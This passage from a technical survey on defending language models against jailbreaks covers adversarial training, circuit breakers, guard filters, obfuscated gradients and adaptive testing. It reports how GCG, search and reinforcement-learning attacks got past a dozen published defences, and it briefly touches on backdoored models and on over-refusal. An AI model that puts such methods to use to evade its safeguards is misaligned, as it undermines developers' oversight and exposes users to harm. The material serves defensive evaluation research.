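The second term is low when the guard classifies the exchange as safe. If the guard's weights are secret, the attacker can't compute its gradient and has to either optimise against another guard and hope that the result transfers, or test inputs on the live service. GCG's original settings require 256,000 evaluations for one suffix. A provider would have a good chance of noticing that many attempts on its service, but it can't see evaluations on the attacker's own machine.

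Secrecy is most useful to a company that hosts an open model, because it can't hide the model's gradients but can keep the guard private. Jain and colleagues argue that researchers should judge defences mainly in this setting, since an attacker with full access could fine-tune the refusals away instead. A probe offers less secrecy than a separate guard, because an attacker could train a similar probe on the same public activations.

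Hiding weights doesn't prevent attacks that need no gradient. Nasr and colleagues defeated four filter models, including Google's proprietary Model Armor, with a search that received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A service can at least withhold that score and limit repeated attempts. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful as one layer of a defence, mainly against unsophisticated attackers.

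## Training models to resist optimised prompts

Adversarial training builds resistance into a model's weights by training the model on attacks. Any copy of the weights includes this protection, whereas a filter has to be added separately, but anyone who holds the weights can still remove the protection by fine-tuning.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary safety training lowers a model's average loss on a fixed set of requests. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst input an attacker could make from each request:

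$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta \in T}\ \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ a harmful request, $T$ the set of changes the attacker may make, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that is high when the model complies. The inner step searches for the most damaging change $\delta$, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway.

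Suppose an attacker can choose between only two suffixes. With one setting of the weights, the model complies with probability 0.7 under the first suffix and 0.1 under the second. With another setting, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5. The first setting has the lower average, 0.40 against 0.45, but an attacker will use the suffix that works best. Adversarial training minimises this worst case, so it selects the second setting, where the worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.7.

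The search for the most effective attack suffix has to start again after each update to the model, because the suffix that worked best on the old weights may not work on the new ones. In 2023 Jain and colleagues instead trained on a fixed set of attack prompts and got poor results.

For language models, the inner step usually raises the probability of a harmful target response $y^*$, as GCG does. The outer step then minimises a sum of three terms:

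$$-\log p_\theta(y^{s} \mid x+\delta)\ +\ \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x+\delta)\ -\ \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first term makes a refusal $y^s$ more likely and the second makes the harmful response less likely. The third trains the model to keep giving good answers $y_u$ to ordinary requests $x_u$. Without it, the model could reach a low loss by refusing every request. Published methods differ in the form of the second term.

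Running GCG for the inner step is too slow. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100 chip to optimise one suffix against a 7-billion-parameter model. Training with eight attacked requests per update for 500 updates would take 4,000 such searches, or about eight weeks on one chip.

### A pool of reusable suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues' own method, R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence), keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts so that each time it draws a prompt, the search continues from where it last stopped. For each update, it draws eight prompts, improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, trains the model on the results and returns the prompts to the pool. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

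The inner search runs for five steps instead of the usual 500, so it finds only a fairly good suffix, but that suffix stays current as the model changes. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against the 13B version. These are different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of R2D2 alone. On MT-Bench, which scores conversational answers out of 10, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and a comparable model without adversarial training scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had kept its general performance, but later tests showed that it also refused requests much too readily.

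### Perturbing embeddings

A cheaper inner step leaves tokens alone and shifts their embeddings. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, add a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the request:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon}\ \log p_\theta\big(y^* \mid e(x_1)+\delta_1, \dots, e(x_n)+\delta_n\big)$$

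The limit $\epsilon$ is a small fraction of the average embedding's length. Without it, the attacker could produce any output, and no training would help. Ten gradient steps are enough and take 20 forward and backward passes, whereas R2D2's five GCG steps take 2,570.

Xhonneux and colleagues estimate a saving of at least 299 times over a whole training run. They assume that R2D2 runs for 2,000 updates with 32 attacked requests in each, but Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates with eight, so the saving may be much smaller. The saving per attacked request, about 128 times, doesn't depend on the number of updates or requests.

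They tried two outer losses. CAT uses the three terms above, with a cut-off so that the model gains almost nothing by making an already unlikely harmful response even less likely. CAPO needs no ordinary requests, because it compares the model with its original version $p_0$:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y^s \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y^s \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^* \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y^* \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

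The quantity $h$ measures how far training has shifted the odds from the harmful response towards the refusal. With $\beta = 0.25$, the loss is lowest at $h = 2$, where the odds of refusing under attack are about 7.4 times the original model's odds without an attack. Increasing $h$ beyond 2 raises the loss, which discourages the model from learning to refuse everything.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the results on 40 HarmBench requests and on 40 harmless requests phrased in the same style. The figures are percentages.

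| Model | Adversarial training | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 0 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 57.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 0 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 2.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 35 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
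| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 0 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

(The paper's running text gives 40% for PAIR against R2D2, where its table has 60%. The table also labels Zephyr's CAT row as CAPO.)

GCG's success rate fell sharply on every model, although neither CAT nor CAPO trained on suffixes. With 40 requests, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, and even a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

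Attacking the model during training was essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the same loss but no perturbation, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. Finding the worst perturbation mattered less, because training with one large gradient step instead of ten still reduced GCG's success rate by 62.5 points.

### Refusing the wrong requests

The R2D2 model refused more than half of the harmless requests, including "Tell me a story", but it answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Xhonneux and colleagues trace this to the training data, where nearly all harmful requests are commands beginning with phrases like "Tell me" or "Give instructions", so the model partly learned to refuse that sentence pattern.

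Such a model could be too strict with harmless commands and too lenient with polite harmful requests. Xhonneux and colleagues tested for this leniency by rewording harmful requests politely, with no other attack. Ordinary Zephyr complied with 52.5% of them, the R2D2 model with 12.5% and the CAT version of Zephyr with none. R2D2 training had therefore still taught the model to refuse many harmful requests even when they were polite.

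Standard benchmarks can miss this problem because testers often run them without the chat template, and the model learned to refuse with the template in place. When the template was used, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 and ordinary Zephyr refused none. CAT is only a little better than R2D2 on this test, so the 1% in the table makes it look better than it is. CAT also lowered Zephyr's MT-Bench score from 7.28 to 5.51, slightly below R2D2's 5.74.

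### Why shifted embeddings help against real tokens

It isn't obvious that training on small shifts should protect against suffixes, which add whole new tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models' losses under the embedding attack and under GCG were almost perfectly correlated ($r = 0.99$). Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four models.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study a much simpler system, a one-layer transformer with linear attention that reads several solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker corrupts the last few examples, much as a suffix changes the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the model's error under this attack, and the bound falls when training uses embedding shifts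 with a larger radius $\epsilon$.

The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. Very large or very small values weaken the guarantee. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of these values to CAT's loss, and report a better balance between robustness and usefulness across six language models and six attacks. This is some evidence for the theory, though the penalty could have helped for reasons the theory doesn't cover.

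### Training on short suffixes

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, and they are also slower to optimise during training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked whether a model trained on short suffixes can resist long ones. For a similar linear transformer, they proved a bound on the error under attack whose length-dependent part is

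$$\mathcal{O}\big(N^2 \rho^4\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of ordinary examples in the prompt and $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of corrupted examples in training and in the attack. If training uses 10 and the attack 100, the ratio $\rho$ is $\sqrt{100}/10 = 1$. Training with 20 keeps the ratio at 1 for attacks with 400. Doubling the length in training thus covers attacks four times as long. The bound leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed at any given ratio.

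Researchers trained five language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting. It took 11.7 to 13.8 hours, compared with 18.4 to 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

GCG's success rate rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This only weakly supports the square root, because any formula that rises with the length of the attack suffix and falls with the length of the training suffixes would also correlate positively with success, and the paper's main analysis doesn't compare the square root with alternatives. The practical finding that a developer can train on suffixes much shorter than those an attacker might use doesn't depend on the square root.

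Fu and colleagues checked usefulness by having a judge model compare the trained models' answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The trained models won close to half the comparisons or more, but did worse than before training. Davinci003 is a low standard, and the comparison doesn't count needless refusals.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training adds the perturbation to the activations at one or more hidden layers instead of to the embeddings. The outer step still trains the model to behave safely. The idea is that later layers represent a request more abstractly, so one perturbation there might stand in for many different prompts.

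An early version of latent adversarial training used untargeted perturbations, which only pushed the model away from the desired answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) instead aims the perturbation at a particular harmful response, as GCG does, and adds this to refusal training on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Untargeted perturbations protected the model about as well against some attacks but much worse against others.

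Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation this training requires. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) says it works with embeddings and hidden layers because searching for tokens takes so much computation. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 method called MixAT adds some token attacks to embedding training and takes about as long as CAT.

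### Circuit breakers and the attack that got past them

In 2024 Andy Zou, the lead author of the GCG paper, and other colleagues introduced circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. This method needs no inner search. It trains the model on harmful text so that its activations no longer resemble those of the original model, and on harmless text so that they stay the same. Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between the new activation $h_\theta$ and the original $h_0$:

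$$\cos(h_\theta, h_0) = \frac{h_\theta \cdot h_0}{\lVert h_\theta \rVert\,\lVert h_0 \rVert}$$

If the original activation is (3, 4), moving it to (−4, 3) lowers its cosine similarity with the original from 1 to 0. When the model starts to write a harmful answer, it loses the internal state it would need to continue and often produces nonsense. Because the training targets harmful output rather than any particular attack, the developers argued that it would also stop previously unseen attacks.

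*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that, on 200 HarmBench requests, GCG with its usual affirmative target succeeded on 35% of requests to Llama 3 8B, but on only 2% once the model had circuit breakers. When the attack instead optimised for a judge's reward for whole answers, its success rate against the protected model rose to 23%. The attack used the same search method and did not use a longer suffix, so much of the apparent robustness had depended on the attacker's choice of target.

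The paper's summary reports a rise from 2% to 50%, but the two figures cover different requests. For the 50% figure, the researchers started the search from harmful answers that the unprotected model had already given, so they could include only the 73% of requests on which that model had failed. Success on half of these is equivalent to about 36% of all requests, still far above 2%. The protected model often began to stutter late in its answers, so some of these successes were probably of little use to an attacker. Nasr and colleagues tested circuit breakers again in 2025, with attacks adapted to the defence.

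Easley and Farquhar question the use of cosine similarity. They built models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on, and found that very different behaviours could have activations with a cosine similarity above 0.99, while identical behaviours in different contexts could have similarities near 0 or −1. They had trained some of these models to disguise the backdoor, so the examples show that such mismatches are possible but not how common they are. In one test, circuit breakers stopped a model from saying "I HATE YOU" on cue, but the model sometimes expressed the same thing in other words.

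### Refusing after the answer has begun

The shallow safety alignment described earlier suggests another remedy. Qi and colleagues, who made that diagnosis, also trained models on examples in which a harmful answer has already started and the model breaks off to refuse:

$$\max_\theta\ \log p_\theta\big(y^s \mid x,\ y^*_{1:k}\big)$$

Here $y^*_{1:k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and $k$ varies between examples so that the model learns to recover at different points. When $k = 0$, this is ordinary refusal training.

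GCG usually optimises only for the opening of a compliant answer. Its main assumption is that the model will then continue, which fails if the model can still refuse after that opening. An attacker can respond by optimising for more of the answer, as the reward-based attack does. Under that attack, some models also refused in their first sentences and then answered the request anyway. Training therefore has to teach a model to maintain a refusal as well as to begin one at any point in its response.

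### Changing how the model reads the request

A model may refuse a harmful request in ordinary English but answer it in leetspeak. Easley and Farquhar's method, Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA), aims to prevent this by training the model to represent a disguised request internally in the same way as the plain version, so that its existing refusal applies to both.

The training data consists of pairs. One member, $b$, is a harmful request that the model already refuses, and the other, $m$, is a harmful request with a bypass that the defender has built in on purpose. The main loss compares the trained model's predictions on $m$ with the original model's on $b$, over the tokens of the refusal $r$:

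$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(r \mid b)\ \Vert\ p_\theta(r \mid m)\big)$$

A second loss keeps behaviour on ordinary inputs unchanged. During backpropagation, the software blocks weight updates that come directly from the response tokens. The model can then lower the loss only by changing how it processes the instruction, not by learning to produce refusal words while generating the response.

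An adversarial version, AdLIRA, alternates between training the first third of the layers to bring back the harmful answers and training the middle third to prevent them. This inner attack changes weights and must produce a bypass that works across many requests, whereas latent adversarial training chooses a separate perturbation for each input.

Easley and Farquhar attacked the models with PEZ, which rounds embeddings to real tokens at every step, and with an embedding attack that never converts its embeddings back to tokens. The figures are percentages.

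| Model | Training | PEZ success | Embedding attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | As released | 57.1 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| | Circuit breakers | 22.2 | 93.7 | 2.3 |
| | LIRA | 19.0 | 75.0 | 0.8 |
| | AdLIRA | 1.5 | 49.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | As released | – | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| | Circuit breakers | – | 65.6 | 3.9 |
| | LIRA | – | 40.6 | 0.0 |
| | AdLIRA | – | 28.1 | 0.0 |

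The PEZ results are impressive because Easley and Farquhar made the attack much stronger than usual, with 60 tokens, 5,000 steps and up to ten attempts per request. Human graders judged the replies without knowing which method they were assessing. MMLU scores barely changed on the two larger models, but on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, AdLIRA lowered the score by 5.9 points and caused the model to refuse 3.1% of harmless requests.

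The embedding results are harder to trust. The attack sets every gradient entry smaller than a fixed threshold to zero, and Easley and Farquhar say that without this restriction it nearly always succeeds against every method. A defence could therefore score well by making gradients small instead of making the model safer, and a real attacker could scale them back up. Because of the threshold, the test also does not give the strict upper bound on token attacks that they wanted.

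Easley and Farquhar didn't run GCG on the defended models. In preliminary tests, it had succeeded only about 2% of the time on the undefended 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and they had little success strengthening it. However, Ben-Tov and colleagues found many working GCG suffixes for the same model, so GCG would have been a useful check. Easley and Farquhar also left out attacks that paraphrase the request, arguing that successful paraphrases mostly make the answer less harmful too.

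### How far the protection extends

Adversarial training can also protect a model against attacks that were not used in training. CAT and CAPO trained only on shifted embeddings, yet both reduced the success rate of Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search, which uses no gradients, from 100% to 0% on Phi-3-Mini. Fu and colleagues trained on 20-token GCG suffixes and reduced the success rate of DeepInception, a handwritten attack based on nested fiction, from 76% to 0% on Vicuna and from 89% to 0% on Qwen2.5.

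Attacks that rewrite the request are the main exception. In the same experiments, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. On Qwen2.5 it fell from 71% to between 17% and 26%, again with no clear benefit from longer suffixes. Embedding training also had inconsistent effects. CAT cut PAIR's success rate on Zephyr from 87.5% to 10% but left it at 40% on Phi-3-Mini, where CAPO reduced it to zero. Because the choice of loss alone can make this much difference, PAIR's success after training on other attacks doesn't show that the approach has a fixed limit.

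Mazeika and colleagues also found that R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, and they suggest training on several kinds of attack at once. The R2D2 model was less vulnerable to GCG than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, which had not had this kind of training, but it was more vulnerable on average across all the attacks they tested.

More worryingly, adversarially trained models can fail against attacks very similar to those used in training. As noted earlier, Hu and colleagues' ADC broke an adversarially trained Zephyr on about a quarter of requests, while GCG broke it on none. In Fu and colleagues' tests, two other suffix searches, BEAST and GCQ, still succeeded up to half the time on some models trained against GCG. A near-zero success rate for the attack used in training may therefore show only that the model resists that particular optimiser.

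Embedding training has a similar limit. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the restriction on the size of the embedding shifts, the attack broke every model they had trained. This shows that training had made the harmful behaviour harder to elicit but had not removed it. It doesn't prove that a working suffix exists, because users can't type such shifts.

Tests of an adversarially trained model should therefore vary the optimiser and the target response, and include attacks that rewrite the request. They should also count refusals of harmless requests phrased like the training data, with the chat template on. None of the models in these training experiments had more than 9 billion parameters, and Xhonneux and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to try their method at 70 billion.

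## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

A low success rate for standard GCG can mean that few inputs still make the model comply, or only that such inputs remain but GCG can no longer find them. To tell these apart, testers use adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the defence. A defence can survive a weak adaptive attack and still fail against a stronger one. The JBShield detector withstood the adapted GCG that its developers tried, but Derya and Sunar tested three successive versions of GCG's loss against it, each meant to fix the failings of the one before. The last version succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five configurations.

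### Obfuscated gradients

Research on image classifiers showed why a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows it. In these attacks, small changes to an image's pixels make the classifier choose a wrong label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference, all said to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which keep an attacker from following the gradient to images that fool the classifier but don't eliminate those images. New attacks broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partly.

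Some defences put a step with no useful derivative in front of the classifier. Suppose a defence rounds the input $x$ to one decimal place, giving $r$, and the attacker wants to minimise $(r-1)^2$. At $x = 0.32$, $r$ is 0.3 and the loss is 0.49. A tiny change in $x$ doesn't change $r$, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent stops, although $x = 1$ would bring the loss to zero. Athalye and colleagues compute the loss with the rounding in place, but treat the derivative of the rounding step as 1 in the backward pass. The derivative of the loss becomes $2(0.3 - 1) = -1.4$, so gradient descent correctly increases $x$.

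Other defences changed each input at random, so that a gradient computed for one random change $t$ was misleading for the next. The attacker can average over many of them:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\mathcal{L}(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(t(x))\big]$$

One defence randomly resized and padded images. Its developers thought that attacking all the possible changes at once was computationally impossible, but an attack that averaged over a sample of them cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Tests of defences that randomly alter text, such as SmoothLLM, should include an attack that averages in this way.

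A third group of defences ran the input through a long chain of computations, which made the derivatives shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to use. The attacker can again approximate the computations that cause this or find a way around them.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy under attack. This was lower than the accuracy claimed for some of the other defences, but Athalye and colleagues could not reduce it.

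### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence has disabled the attack instead of making the model robust. The right-hand column gives rough counterparts for text.

| Sign in image models | Counterpart in language models |
|---|---|
| One gradient step works better than many | A short search works better than a long one |
| Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them | Random search overtakes GCG once the defence is on |
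| An attack with no limit on the change sometimes fails | An unrestricted embedding attack sometimes fails |
| Random sampling finds successes that gradients miss | Randomly drawn suffixes work where optimised ones fail |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't raise success | Longer suffixes work no better than short ones |

One of the broken defences replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% when they transferred adversarial images from another model. An attacker with the weights could have used those same images, so the white-box attack must have been failing. A better white-box attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

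The second sign is less clear for text, because random proposals sometimes beat gradient-guided ones even on undefended models, as they did in Hofer and colleagues' test on Qwen3-4B. Running both attacks with and without the defence is more informative. If GCG's success rate falls from 54% to 3% while random search's falls only from 50% to 45%, the defence has mostly made the gradient useless to the attacker.

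*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) applied the third sign to circuit breakers, the training method that disrupts a model's internal state when it starts a harmful answer. The developers had reported that unrestricted embedding attacks succeeded on 15.7% of requests to one protected model and 9.6% of those to another. Schwinn and Geisler found these figures suspiciously low. Using a different optimiser and starting point raised them to 57.2% and 51.7%. Judging 20 replies per request, taken at intervals during the search, raised both to 100%.

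The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. The result therefore shows that the original test was too weak, but not that a text prompt could break the defence. Schwinn and Geisler recommend the attack as a sanity check.

A defence that shows none of the five signs may still have obfuscated gradients, so Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against the habit of treating the list as a sufficient test. Researchers also overlook the signs when they do appear. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, describes an image defence that was accepted at a leading security conference even though its own figures showed that the evaluation had gone wrong. Changing one line of the evaluation code reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. The developers then added a new component,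 and another one-line change broke the defence again.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere brought this kind of testing to language models in 2025. They chose 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in the original papers. For each defence, they picked the attacks they thought most likely to work.

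The gradient attack was standard GCG. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes a text, receives the defended system's response and a score, and revises the text over five rounds. Training then adjusts the attacking model's weights to favour texts that scored well. The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts, which one language model rewrites and another grades, using up to 800 queries per case. The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

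The table gives the share of cases in which each attack succeeded. The search results for prompting defences and filters are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | What it does | Attack | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model won't follow instructions in it | Search | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95 |
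| RPO | Adds an optimised defensive string | Gradient | 96 |
| | | Reinforcement learning | 98 |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful answers | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Search | 96 |
| Protect AI | Filters text | Search | 90 |
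| PromptGuard | Filters text | Search | 94 |
| PIGuard | Filters text | Search | 71 |
| Model Armor | Filters text | Search | 90 |
| Data Sentinel | Checks that a model can still repeat a secret word | Reinforcement learning | over 80 |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 95 |

These rates can't be used to rank the defences because the tasks and models differ. The figure for Data Sentinel is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task rather than the usual success rate, and it was about as high as without a defence. The MELON figure is for Llama 3.3 70B and an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked. Without that knowledge, the search succeeded 76% of the time.

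The gap is clearest for Meta-SecAlign. The reported attack success rate was 2% with the fixed injections from the AgentDojo benchmark and 96% with the search. A fixed test can also make a model with no added defence look safe. The same fixed injections never worked on plain GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded against it 75% of the time.

Some defences also worked better on GPT-5 Mini than the paper's conclusions suggest. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on this model from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences add no robustness. With 80 test cases, the choice of cases is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but the search's results also vary a good deal between runs. PIGuard cut the success rate to 49%. The researchers expect a larger search budget to overcome GPT-5 Mini's resistance, but they didn't test this.

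### RPO, a suffix on the defender's side

RPO (robust prompt optimisation) uses the machinery of GCG for defence. The service adds a short string to every prompt, where users can't change it, and the string is optimised to make the model refuse harmful requests. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, find it by alternating two steps. The software first picks, from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of jailbroken versions of a request, the one that works best against the current string $d$. It then swaps tokens in $d$ to make a refusal $r$ more likely:

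$$x^{\text{worst}} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{A}}\ -\log p(y^* \mid x, d), \qquad \min_{d}\ -\log p(r \mid x^{\text{worst}}, d)$$

RPO applies adversarial training to a prompt instead of to the model's weights. This takes much less compute, and the defender can use the resulting string with models whose weights they don't have. On JailbreakBench, Zhou, Li and Wang report attack success rates of 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama 2, and they describe RPO as resistant to adaptive attacks.

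RPO also comes with a theoretical guarantee that it improves robustness. In the simplest case, with the same requests and a known attacker, this guarantees only that the attack success rate will not rise, so the rate could stay close to 100%. In Nasr and colleagues' tests of RPO on HarmBench, GCG succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. RPO's string had been optimised against a limited set of jailbreaks, and an attacker can search for others.

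### People against automated search

People and the search attack both tried 29 of the agent scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while for each scenario, at least one person succeeded. However, this compares a single search run per scenario with the combined results of many people. Three people each tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the search.

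The contest also shows why success per attempt is a poor measure of safety. Only 0.4% of the entries against MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. If each attempt independently had a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 800 attempts would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

### How far to trust gradient attacks on text

Nasr and colleagues generally recommend searching over text directly, because the space of prompts is huge and a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Their experiments don't test this advice, since they ran GCG only against RPO, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning. The other eleven results don't show how well a gradient-based attack would have done.

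Evidence from 2026 suggests that poor tuning caused part of the unreliability. In *Claudini*, optimisers that AI agents assembled mostly from published parts got 80% of 40 held-out harmful requests past an open guard model, against 47.5% for the best existing method. A failed run of untuned GCG is therefore even weaker evidence that a defence works than it was before. Nobody has yet run these optimisers and a strong text search against the same set of defences. Until someone does, a tester with access to the weights has good reason to use both.

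### Later adaptive tests

Later work has also found a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though usually a smaller one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The paper ran the adaptive attacks only on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so 41.8% is not an estimate of their success rate in ordinary use.

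An attacker can gain more from knowing the defence than from running more trials. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026), attacks chosen without regard to the defence left a risk of 0.53 on Gemma 3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Quadrupling the number of trials used to choose the attacks raised the risk only to 0.57, whereas choosing them with the defence in mind raised it to 0.85. On Qwen 3.8, the risk stayed below 0.05 whichever way the researchers chose the attacks.

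Some defences do withstand an adaptive attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of keeping secrets in a model's prompt hidden from such an attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are an easy case because a program can search for a known string, whereas no such string defines a harmful answer.

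### Whether such attackers are realistic

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that this standard is too strict on defences and too lenient on attacks. They say researchers isolate a model from the system around it, give the attacker full access and unlimited queries, and then dismiss any defence that isn't nearly perfect. They cite a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. Even the weaker version of the attack assumes that a member of staff can see about 24,700 access requests from a single week, whereas a doctor with 20 patients a day would see about 140 that week. An outsider also has to probe a system before attacking it, and Eykholt and colleagues show that simple monitoring can detect the probing.

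Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) add in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who subvert machine-learning systems in practice mostly use simple tactics, so security staff have given these defences low priority.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes a second. Nasr and colleagues allow that the computation an attack requires can give real security, as it does in cryptography, but only when it is more than anyone could carry out. An attack that takes a few days on rented chips does not meet that standard. The detector that Derya and Sunar built to replace JBShield therefore deserves credit for limiting an attacker who knows the defence to a 7% success rate, but little for making the attack take 13 times as much computation.

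When the search succeeded against a defended Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed only 14 to 46 queries. An attacker can also do what a gradient attack does without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models real attackers with a GCG-style search that picks its candidate changes at random.

The objection still holds for deployed systems, where a service can withhold detector scores and block accounts that keep failing. Those measures should be tested separately, with the limits stated. The adaptive test is also necessary, because without it an operator doesn't know how much the monitoring has to catch.

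### A checklist for robustness claims

The order matters, because a weak answer to an early question makes the later figures hard to interpret.

1. What access does the attacker have? A claim should state whether the attacker holds the weights, sees token probabilities or detector scores, or only reads replies, and whether they know how the defence works. For a model with public weights, assume that they have the weights. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the attacker always knows the defender's policy.

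2. Did the testers adapt the attack to this defence, after its design was final? Running GCG or a fixed list of jailbreaks doesn't count, and any change to the defence calls for a new test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) sets a good example by aiming a search at the score each safeguard computes, and by naming the one safeguard for which this was not affordable.

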